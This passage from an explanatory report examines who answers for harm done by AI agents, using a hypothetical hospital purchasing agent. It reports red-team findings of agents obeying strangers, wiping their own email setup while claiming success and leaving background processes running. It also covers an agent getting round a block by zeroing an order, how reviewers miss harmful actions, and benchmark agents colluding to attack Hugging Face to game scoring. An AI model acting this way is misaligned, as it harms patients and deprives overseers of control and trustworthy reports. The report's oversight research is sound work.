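The hospital's arrangement looks weak on this condition. The chief pharmacist understands what a missing drug does to patients but may have little idea how the agent behaves when its two aims conflict. The developer's engineers know more about the agent but have never heard of this drug. The condition allows for more than one person, so their knowledge could arguably be combined, but only if the engineers tell the chief pharmacist that the agent may treat standing orders as savings, or the chief pharmacist tells the engineers which orders must never lapse. If neither happened, nobody was able to see the danger,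 and the hospital failed the condition from the day it switched the agent on.

The Catholic requirement of identifiable people is like tracing, except that it doesn't demand understanding from those people. Adding that demand makes the requirement much harder to meet, and also protects people whom an organisation might name for convenience.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest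 human operator.

The purchasing officer could easily become one. After the shortage, the hospital's records might show that the officer closed an alert about the cancelled order at 11.42 on a Tuesday. Several people would be glad for the inquiry to stop there. The developer could say that its product gave a warning, and the chief pharmacist could say that the hospital had a human in the loop. Yet the entry would look the same whether the officer had assessed the alert or simply dismissed it. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that recorded data alone cannot show whether a human intervention was substantive or ceremonial.

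Some Catholic commentary could encourage this mistake if people applied it carelessly. In *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a reminder of ‘moral responsibility’ in AI oversight, expert says*, Arocho Esteves quotes the theologian David Kirchhoffer, who wants human oversight built into all AI, "especially at key decision points", and wants moral responsibility to rest with those who exercise it. This is fair if the people at those points can really decide, but otherwise it is likely to create crumple zones. Kirchhoffer seems aware of the problem, since he says in the same interview that he risks following bad advice if he lacks the expertise to check an AI's answers.

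The idea can also serve as an excuse. The bakery driver who looked at her phone was also the nearest human, and she deserved the blame. Blame should depend on whether the person could have prevented the harm with the time, information and authority they had. There is now some evidence on whether people who supervise agents can do so.

### How well people supervise agents

Most of the evidence concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the results. But they cared more about making oversight efficient than making it perfect, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers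 were experienced and worked in well-resourced organisations, so a purchasing officer would probably find overseeing an agent harder.

Supervision also varies with the user's experience and the complexity of the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show how much these users missed, because they interrupt only when they notice something. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87%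 of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

By August, Anthropic had better evidence on what people miss. Users of Claude Code were approving 97% of its requests for permission, but most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. So Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A program that automatically classifies commands as safe or unsafe blocked 89% of the same commands.

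Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. People guarding their own systems might do better, but they would have to do far better to close the gap. The decline over a session also fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Attackers could exploit this, and the *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

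The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more when they have something worth judging. The chief pharmacist might therefore achieve more by reviewing a weekly purchasing plan than the officer does by approving single orders. An agent can depart from its plan, though, and Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

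People who take the time to check an AI agent's work can still miss many of its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

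Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the hospital should choose a reviewer who knows medicines over one who knows AI. Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

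A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is worrying if an agent usually works, because its reviewer will spend nearly all of the 90 days in a trouble-free stretch.

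Showing reviewers more of what an agent did may not help them judge its work more accurately. In 2023, before agents were in wide use, an OpenAI paper on governing them called the "legibility of agent activity" a critical practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps people in three studies with 12 participants each, using an agent that browses the web. The usual record of steps was so long that people missed small but important errors. In the last study, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion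 of accountability".

These studies last about an hour, but the hospital's agent runs for three months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that over longer periods, the work of oversight makes people worse at it. One reason is that people lose skills they don't use, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep doing some of the work themselves. Their position paper does not test these remedies, so it is still unclear how much they would help with agents.

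### What the purchasing officer can fairly answer for

If the officer spent two minutes checking each of the agent's 133 or so daily actions, the work would take 4.4 hours every day, weekends included, and 400 hours over the 90 days. The hospital would be paying the officer to click through price comparisons for more than half of each working day, and the evidence suggests that the officer's attention would fade long before the end. So the officer needs some kind of filter to narrow down which actions to review.

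Suppose the filter flags 90% of harmful actions and the officer catches 80% of those. Of every 100 harmful actions, the officer stops 72, reviews but fails to stop 18, and never sees the other 10.

The officer's 80% rate is a generous assumption. The table keeps the filter at 90% but replaces the 80% with rates from the studies.

| Flagged harmful actions the officer catches | Basis | All harmful actions stopped |
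|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption | 72% |
| 39% | Hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues | 35% |
| 14% | Dangerous commands in Anthropic's test | 12% |
| 5% | The same test, after 50 or more requests | 4.5% |

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for the hospital, because the people in those studies had no flags for possible problems. How much a flag helps depends on how often it is a false alarm. If 12 of the 12,000 actions are harmful and the filter also flags 2% of the harmless ones, the officer gets about three alerts a day, and roughly one in 23 involves a harmful action. If it flags 20% of the harmless ones, the officer gets 27 alerts a day, and one in 223 involves a harmful action. A person could do the first job well for three months but not the second, even though the officer's job title and login are the same in both cases.

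The hospital could also let the filter block actions outright. If nobody could release a blocked action, the filter would stop 90% of harmful actions, but it would also stop many harmless ones, including some orders that patients need. Anthropic's test suggests that a person adds little as a second detector. The testers refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89%. People are more useful for deciding what the filter should block and for closely reviewing the few actions that need it. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. If the hospital's agent were similar, that would be 96 actions in 90 days, or about one a day, and the officer could spend twenty minutes on each. The officer's review would have to include cancelled orders, even though a phone call can sometimes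 restore them.

The officer cannot fairly be held responsible for the 10 in every 100 harmful actions that never produced an alert. The developer is responsible for how well the filter works, and the chief pharmacist for relying on it. The chief pharmacist is also responsible for the total of 28 that get through, because anyone could have calculated that total before the agent started. The hospital accepted in advance that some harmful orders would get through, even though nobody could have known which ones.

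The officer saw the remaining 18 and let them through. If the alert showed that the agent had cancelled the standing order for a drug with no substitute and six days of stock, and the officer closed it unread on a day with only three alerts, it is fair to blame the officer. If it read "order schedule optimised" and was one of 200 that morning, the officer owes the inquiry an honest account of what happened and little else. In an intermediate case, the officer noticed weeks earlier that the alerts had become unmanageable and told no one. That officer is at fault for not reporting the problem, but not for every alert missed afterwards.

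The hospital could have checked the officer's reviews without waiting for the officer to speak up. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very short response times can indicate rubber-stamping. If the officer had been closing alerts in three seconds since the first month, the chief pharmacist could have seen it in those records. The hospital could also have planted an occasional bad cancellation, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and measured the 80% instead of assuming it.

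## Following authority when agents delegate to other agents

The purchasing officer sees only what the hospital's own agent does. That agent relies on forecasts from a second agent and messages from a third, and either could have led it to cancel the order. To trace one of those agents back to a person, an investigator has to find out which agent it was, whom it acted for, what that person allowed it to do and whether the permission was still in force. Engineers have proposed several ways to make this possible, most of which adapt the systems people already use to log in to websites.

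### Giving each agent an identity

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) described what such an identifier might contain. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single aircraft and can be used to find its maintenance history. A model's name is too broad, because thousands of customers may be using the same model at once, so they propose an ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's continuous session with a system. The company that runs the system would issue the ID and attach information to it, such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that this one created or that created it.

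When agents delegate to other agents, the links between parent and child agents matter most. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user, with a warrant if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

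Digital signatures can show who issued an ID and that nobody has altered it since. But the issuer must also tie the ID to a particular agent's messages, or another agent could present it as its own. Users can also break such links, for instance by copying one session's contents into a new one. Chan and colleagues warn investigators against treating an ID as conclusive, because a misused ID could lead them to an innocent person.

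With an ID, the supplier would know which agent had cancelled the hospital's order, but not whether the hospital had allowed that agent to cancel anything.

### Signing over a limited authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing permission by building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without knowing the airline password. These standards use tokens, small digital files that a service can check.

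The hospital would need three tokens. The hospital's login provider signs the first, which identifies the chief pharmacist. The second describes the agent, which the chief pharmacist has registered with the same provider. The chief pharmacist signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The ordering system checks all three before it accepts an instruction. The delegation token can also contain an address where the ordering system can check whether the chief pharmacist has since withdrawn the authority.

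Writing down the limits is harder than signing them. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about which records an agent may open, but it cannot enforce an instruction to reduce waste sensibly. South and colleagues therefore want the basic limits to concern resources, such as files and accounts. A person could write the limits in plain language, have a language model translate them into formal rules and check the result before approving it. "Leave critical medicines alone" would then become a list of drugs, and any drug missing from the list would be unprotected. The chief pharmacist's signature would therefore give only as much assurance as the check behind it. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

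### Tying the agent to its code and its owner

A thief who steals an agent's digital key can run different software under the agent's name. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by making the program itself part of the agent's identity. They argue that AI has no legal status and that the law of agency attributes an agent's acts to its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), so every agent should be bound to a principal in a way that outsiders can verify.

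In their system, a user first proves that they are a real person, without having to reveal their name. The user then stores a face template in the agent's settings and registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the agent's program and settings. For each task, the user passes a face check and signs a credential stating what the agent may do and for how long. The agent later produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the registered program ran correctly for its registered user without seeing the private data involved.

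On an ordinary computer, Lin and colleagues' prototype took 15 seconds to produce the proof for the face check and about 40 seconds for each step of a task. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. At 133 actions a day, the hospital's agent would need about an hour and a half of computing a day, which is manageable. But each proof incorporates the earlier ones and was about 250 kilobytes larger than the last. If that growth continued, the proof would reach about 3 gigabytes after 12,000 actions.

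Faster computers would not solve the more serious problems. When an agent orders medicines at three in the morning, nobody is in front of a camera, so either the face check happens only once, at the start, or a person has to attend every sensitive step. The language model usually runs on another company's server, and the proof shows only that an answer came from that server, not that the answer was good. The registered user can also be an organisation or part of one, as in one of Lin and colleagues' examples, where a sales agent is registered to a retailer's sales division. This identifies an organisation that might have to pay, but the Catholic requirement is to identify people, so someone would still have to find out who in that division set the agent to work.

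| Proposal | What someone issues | Who vouches for it | Limits that travel with it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | An ID for one running instance | The company that runs the system | None, since the ID describes the agent and grants it nothing | Services block the ID, or the company shuts the agent down |
| South and colleagues | Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation | The login provider for the user's identity, the user for the delegation | Permitted resources and tasks, expiry date | The delegation expires or the user revokes it |
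| Lin and colleagues | A public record of the agent's code and user, and a credential for each task | The user, after a face check | Task, permissions, period of validity | The user deregisters the agent, or the credential expires |

### Permission to delegate again

All of this is manageable when one person authorises one agent. When that agent passes work to another, the usual principle is that permissions may shrink at each step but never grow. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires services to check the whole chain of delegation and confirm that nobody has passed on more permissions than they had. It recommends time limits and lets each organisation decide whether to limit the length of the chain.

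Tomašev and colleagues suggest using permission tokens that each agent can restrict further before passing them on. The purchasing agent might have permission to read stock records and place orders, but give the forecasting sub-agent permission only to read last year's figures for one group of drugs. However, they point out that the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to give an agent access to only part of a tool. An agent connected to the ordering system through it could therefore be able to cancel orders as well as place them.

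Official standards are further behind. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person. Established standards can confirm which software is connecting, and they handle a single delegation well. For longer chains, no widely used token carries a verifiable history of the delegations, and services don't share a vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company's token permits an agent to "manage inventory" and the next permits it to "adjust orders", no program can reliably determine whether the second permission is narrower.

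In April 2026, the most comprehensive draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, still had "TODO Security" where its security analysis should have been. NIST, the US standards agency, had published a concept paper that named the main problems but gave no guidance on implementation. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

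The Catholic Church has much older rules for delegating authority. Canon 137 of its Code of Canon Law governs the delegation of executive power, such as a bishop's power to grant a dispensation. Applying the canon to software is only an analogy, with no Church authority behind it.

Under the canon, someone to whom a bishop has delegated power for a whole class of cases may subdelegate it only for individual cases. Someone who received it for a single act may not subdelegate it without the bishop's express permission. A subdelegate may not pass the power on unless the original delegator expressly allowed it. Delegates of the Holy See may subdelegate more freely, but not if the Holy See chose them for their personal qualities.

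Under this rule, the hospital's purchasing agent could ask a sub-agent for one particular forecast but could not hand over forecasting in general. The sub-agent could not bring in a further agent unless the chief pharmacist had authorised it. The technical proposals mostly let a chain continue as long as each permission is narrower than the last, whereas the canon stops it early unless someone with authority has agreed to extend it. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency comes close to the canon's approach. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its guidance prohibits agents from delegating privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

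The stricter rule makes sense because narrowing a permission limits what the next agent can do but doesn't ensure that it does the job well. The hospital may have tested the purchasing agent for weeks, but those results don't apply to a sub-agent that nobody at the hospital has heard of. The rule also slows the work, because an agent that needs permission for every new helper will often be waiting for an answer.

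### Who pays when an agent "assumes" liability

A long chain of delegation can leave the person at the top nominally in charge of agents they could not reasonably be expected to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks," points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human to renew its authority.

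Without a firebreak, they would let liability follow the contracts. If the forecasting sub-agent makes a costly mistake, the hospital claims against whoever supplied the purchasing agent, and that supplier claims against whoever supplied the forecast. With a firebreak, the hospital doesn't bear the risk that the second claim fails, because the first supplier has in effect insured it against losses caused by agents further down the chain.

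An agent owns nothing, so it cannot insure anybody. When an agent "assumes" liability, the money has to come from the company behind it, that company's insurer or funds that someone has set aside. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a bond, which they lose if the work proves faulty. In one of their illustrations, an agent bids five dollars' worth of digital currency for a job and offers a bond of fifty cents. A bond that small might discourage frivolous bids, but it would not cover the cost of a postponed treatment. A company with few assets could let its agents assume liability for almost anything and go bankrupt after the first large claim.

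They also suggest spending mandates, which are signed permissions that cap how much money an agent can commit. A spending cap would not have helped the hospital, because cancelling an order costs nothing at the time.

A firebreak can therefore work only if an identifiable company has agreed beforehand to be bound by the agent's acceptance and has the money or insurance to pay. Even then, it mainly determines which businesses in the chain owe money to the others. The patient has no contract with any of them and would turn to the hospital. The hospital also could not use a firebreak to pass on its duty to explain why it had put the agent in charge of medicines.

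The option to halt and request approval is more useful here, provided the agent rarely has to use it. If every handover to a sub-agent triggered a request, the chief pharmacist would soon approve them without reading them, as people do with other frequent prompts. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. The hospital's agent might take about one such action a day, so someone could consider each request properly. The hospital would still need a rule for handling urgent orders while the agent waits.

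### Agents that take orders from strangers

These schemes assume that an agent acts for the person who authorised it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that agents often did what other people wanted. They set up six agents with email accounts, a chat service and their own virtual computers, and gave each agent a human owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

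One researcher asked an agent he did not own for a list of recent emails, claiming to be in a hurry. The agent sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email but disclosed the number when asked for the email itself.

In a third case, a researcher told an agent a secret and asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a more drastic step, it wiped its own email setup and reported success, although the message was still on the email provider's server. The agent's owner learned of this afterwards and had to reinstall the software.

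The failures could also spread from one agent to another. A researcher got an agent he didn't own to store a link to rules that he could edit, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. The researcher could then influence both agents, though neither owner had given him any authority.

Shapira and colleagues explain that a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text. Its settings can name the owner, but the model has no reliable way to check who is writing. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had written last.

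A delegation token does not solve this problem, because the agent and its permissions are genuine and the token therefore passes a service's checks. Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. Suppose the supplier's agent had told the hospital's purchasing agent that a new delivery schedule replaced the standing order, which could now be cancelled. The purchasing agent might have cancelled the order, and every credential would have led back to the chief pharmacist.

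The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, since the researchers were looking for them. The agents also ran on early software and had unusually free access to their computers. Some attacks failed, including a request for help faking an email's sender.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault for the wiped email setup lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and dividing responsibility among the candidates is a separate problem. But every candidate except the agent is a person or organisation that could be found. Tracing worked in this case, partly because everyone in the laboratory knew one another. The owner was easy to identify but had no control over what happened, so a register of owners would have identified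 the person whose property the agent had damaged.

### Where the chain breaks

The most common weak point is where a delegation crosses from one company to another. A hospital can check tokens from its own login provider, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a service usually has no basis for trusting another company's provider or verifying a delegation made there. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each party monitor the next and send a signed report back up the chain. The developer would then vouch for the forecasting firm's work, perhaps without naming the firm, since companies may not want customers to know their suppliers. The hospital would have to trust the developer's checks, ideally because an independent body had certified them. Many supply chains already work this way, but an injured person may need several companies' cooperation to reach the one responsible.

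Some agents have no registered owner. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an openly available model, and then no company can give the agent an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could slow down agents without IDs instead of blocking them, and require IDs for consequential actions such as large payments. A medicine supplier could reasonably require an ID before accepting a cancellation.

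Agents inside well-run organisations can be almost as anonymous. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If five programs use the pharmacy's key, the supplier's records show only that "the pharmacy" cancelled the order, not which program did it or who had set it up.

An agent can also keep working after its task has ended. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, and the agent started two background programs with no stopping point, then reported that the setup was complete. When the same agent and a second one were told to respond to each other's messages, they did so for at least nine days. An expiry date on a permission would cut such programs off from outside services, though they could still run on the owner's computer. Tomašev and colleagues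 also want revoking a permission to cancel every permission further down the chain, which requires someone to know how far the chain extends.

In canon law, delegated power ends when the delegate completes the task, the time runs out or the purpose no longer exists, but it does not normally end when the delegator leaves office (canon 142). The hospital would do better to reverse that last rule for AI agents. If the chief pharmacist resigns in week five, the agent's permission should lapse unless a successor signs a new one, because otherwise the agent would spend seven weeks acting for someone who can no longer stop it.

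Identifying the person behind every agent would create its own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could track an agent's ID across sites as they track web users with cookies, and that governments could force the companies running agents to reveal who is using them. Services might also rank people by their agents' histories and turn some away unfairly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

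Privacy matters far more for someone whose agent looks up symptoms or contacts a lawyer than for a hospital buying medicines. Traceability requires that someone with a good reason can identify the person behind an agent, which is possible without showing that person's name to every website. A private user's name could stay sealed until a court asks for it. A hospital has little claim to such secrecy and could publish the name or office of whoever is responsible for its purchasing agent.

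### The hospital's chain, link by link

The chain began before any software was involved, when the hospital gave its chief pharmacist authority over medicines. The chief pharmacist then authorised the purchasing agent by giving it a login that could cancel any order. This second link is the easiest to trace and was the easiest to limit. If the agent had instead been given a delegation token that covered placing orders but not cancelling them, the ordering system would have rejected the cancellation.

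The next link is less clear if the developer rents the forecasting sub-agent from another firm. The purchasing agent requests the forecasts, but the developer decided that it should, and the chief pharmacist may not know that the other firm exists. Contracts link the hospital to the developer and the developer to the forecasting firm. A rule like canon 137 would require the developer to disclose the arrangement and get the chief pharmacist's agreement if the forecasting firm wanted to pass the work on again.

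The supplier's agent gets its authority from the supplier, so tracing that authority leads to somebody in the supplier's sales department. The hospital needed to know whether the agent could commit the supplier to a replacement delivery or only discuss one. A signed delegation token could have settled this before the purchasing agent relied on the promise.

Even a complete trace of authority would not establish what caused the shortage. The forecasting sub-agent had no power to cancel an order, but its low estimate may have led to the cancellation. The supplier's agent had no authority from the hospital, yet its promise may have mattered more than anything the chief pharmacist signed. The purchasing agent was allowed to cancel the order and did, but if the supplier was about to run out of the drug anyway, the cancellation made no difference. To decide between these explanations, the hospital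 needs records of what each agent received and did, as well as proof of what each was allowed to do.

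## Reconstructing what happened from the records

An inquiry into the drug shortage would work backwards from the cancelled order. It would need to find out what demand estimate the purchasing agent received, what the supplier's agent promised and what the purchasing officer saw on the screen. All of this would have happened weeks earlier, mostly in software, and left no trace unless someone had arranged to keep one. Leo XIV wants people to be able to reconstruct wartime decisions involving AI systems, and the hospital's patients have much the same need.

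### What an investigator needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence. An investigator needs to know the action, its context, whether it complied with the applicable rule, and which people and software were behind it. The investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the record, which a log can lack even if it contains everything else.

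If the entry in the hospital's log is only "order updated, 14:06", it shows that something happened but not which drug or quantity was involved. Even detailed entries can mislead if the log covers only actions that succeeded. The agent might have tried to cancel the order on Monday, been blocked, and got the same result on Tuesday by cutting the quantity to zero. Without a record of Monday's attempt, getting round a safeguard looks like routine stock management. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools often don't record retries, approvals and handovers between agents.

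Checking the records against a rule can show that the agent complied or that it broke the rule, or the records may not be enough to tell. If the hospital requires a pharmacist's approval to cancel critical medicines but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether a given cancellation was approved, however many events it contains.

Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, mathematical fingerprints link the entries, so changing one breaks the sequence. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without trusting the hospital's system. The hospital has to choose a level before the agent starts, because signing the log after the shortage would show only that nobody had altered it after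 it was signed.

Such records take little computing time. A program by some of the same researchers checks each action before it runs and writes a signed entry, which typically adds 8.3 milliseconds, or less than two minutes for 12,000 actions over 90 days. But the program is more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording who set that agent to work, and a patient would want to know who did. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own tools, have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish, and have not worked out how to reconcile detailed records with privacy law. A pharmacy agent's log could easily contain details about patients.

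### How much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record supports tracing. Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions that investigators can use the record to trace all the way from whatever carried out the action to whoever originated it. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links they can recover, counting back from the action until the first gap.

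If the hospital can recover the full chain for 11,400 of the 12,000 actions, its Attribution Completeness is 11,400 ÷ 12,000, or 95%. But the cancellation that led to the shortage may be among the other 600. If 12 of the 12,000 actions were harmful and the gaps fell at random, the chance that at least one harmful action had an incomplete chain would be 46%. The real risk is probably higher, because records tend to be worst around retries and handovers, where things are also likely to go wrong.

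The score also depends on which actions count as relevant. On the earlier estimate, about 96 of the agent's actions would be irreversible. If all 96 were among the 600 with incomplete chains, the hospital would score 95% overall but zero on the irreversible actions. Because those actions matter most, the hospital should score them separately.

Gaps also compound along the chain. A typical chain in *Auditable Agents* has five links: a user, an agent, an add-on skill that the agent uses, a tool and an outside service. If the record preserves each link 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it preserves the full chain 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. About 2,700 of the hospital's 12,000 actions would then lack a complete chain. To preserve the full chain 95% of the time, the record would have to preserve each link 99% of the time. The gaps may not be independent, though. At 95% per link, the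 record would preserve the full chain 95% of the time if every gap affected all five links together, and 75% of the time if gaps never coincided.

In the same example, the average depth is 4.3 links out of five. That is a higher proportion than 77%, but depth is counted from the software that carried out the action, so the links nearest the person are the first to be lost. A record that preserves only four of the five links identifies the service, the tool, the skill and the agent, but not the user.

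### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

Several research groups have tested whether language models can use the logs of failed runs to identify which agent and which step caused the failure.

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on a question. Three experts went through the logs by hand to find each failure's "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time worked better for finding the right step, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and the models almost never found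 the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

The experts found it hard too. They spent 84 hours on the 184 logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained what each agent had written but not what it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures along with the agents' inputs, instructions and tools. A model given the full records found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system. This is the most useful result for the hospital because it is easy to act on. The log should contain the forecast the purchasing agent received as well as the cancellation that followed.

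Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, applied a better method to the older logs. Their program starts where the failure became visible and traces which earlier information each step relied on. It also looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without making progress. It then selects up to four possible causes and has a language model judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling* gives separate results for one hand-built system and for teams of agents that another program assembled. *ASCon* (2026) reports even higher scores on a different set of failures.

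| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures, full records | 66% | 30% |
| The same failures, full records and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, 58 failures of the hand-built system | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, 126 failures of the assembled teams | 67% | 50% |
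| *ASCon*, a different set of failures | 82% | 64% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The 50% in the sixth row comes from logs of ten steps or fewer, where random guessing finds the right step 19% of the time. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. The problem is close to solved for runs by a single agent, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves such runs out of its tests because scores on them are nearly at the maximum. Following an error from one agent to another remains hard.

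These logs have at most 130 steps and the hospital's has 12,000, but an investigator would not need to search them all. Unlike the purchasing officer, who had to watch everything, the investigator already knows which drug ran out. If the agent dealt with 300 drugs equally often, only about 40 of its actions would concern this one. Finding those 40 is easy if someone designed the log to label each action with the drug it affects, and tedious otherwise.

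A more basic problem is that researchers disagree about which error to blame for a failure, so the same log can lead them to different culprits. Suppose that either a correct forecast or leaving the order in place would have prevented the shortage. On Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earliest decisive error is the forecast, so the forecasting sub-agent is "responsible". If a later part of the system was supposed to catch the mistake, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the point where it didn't. On that rule, the purchasing agent is at fault if it was supposed to check forecasts. If the rule were applied to people as well, the fault would often fall on the purchasing officer, who had the last chance to catch the error.

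Both definitions serve developers who want to know which part to repair, and even mediocre accuracy helps them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the hand-built system, the best method came within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time, and all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer with a hundred failed runs can therefore learn which component to fix first. But the patient is asking about one cancellation, and a method that is right a third of the time is no basis for telling the patient, or the forecasting firm, who caused it.

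### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real test of all of this. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 later joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Most of them joined the attack hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

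Two members of METR's staff and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

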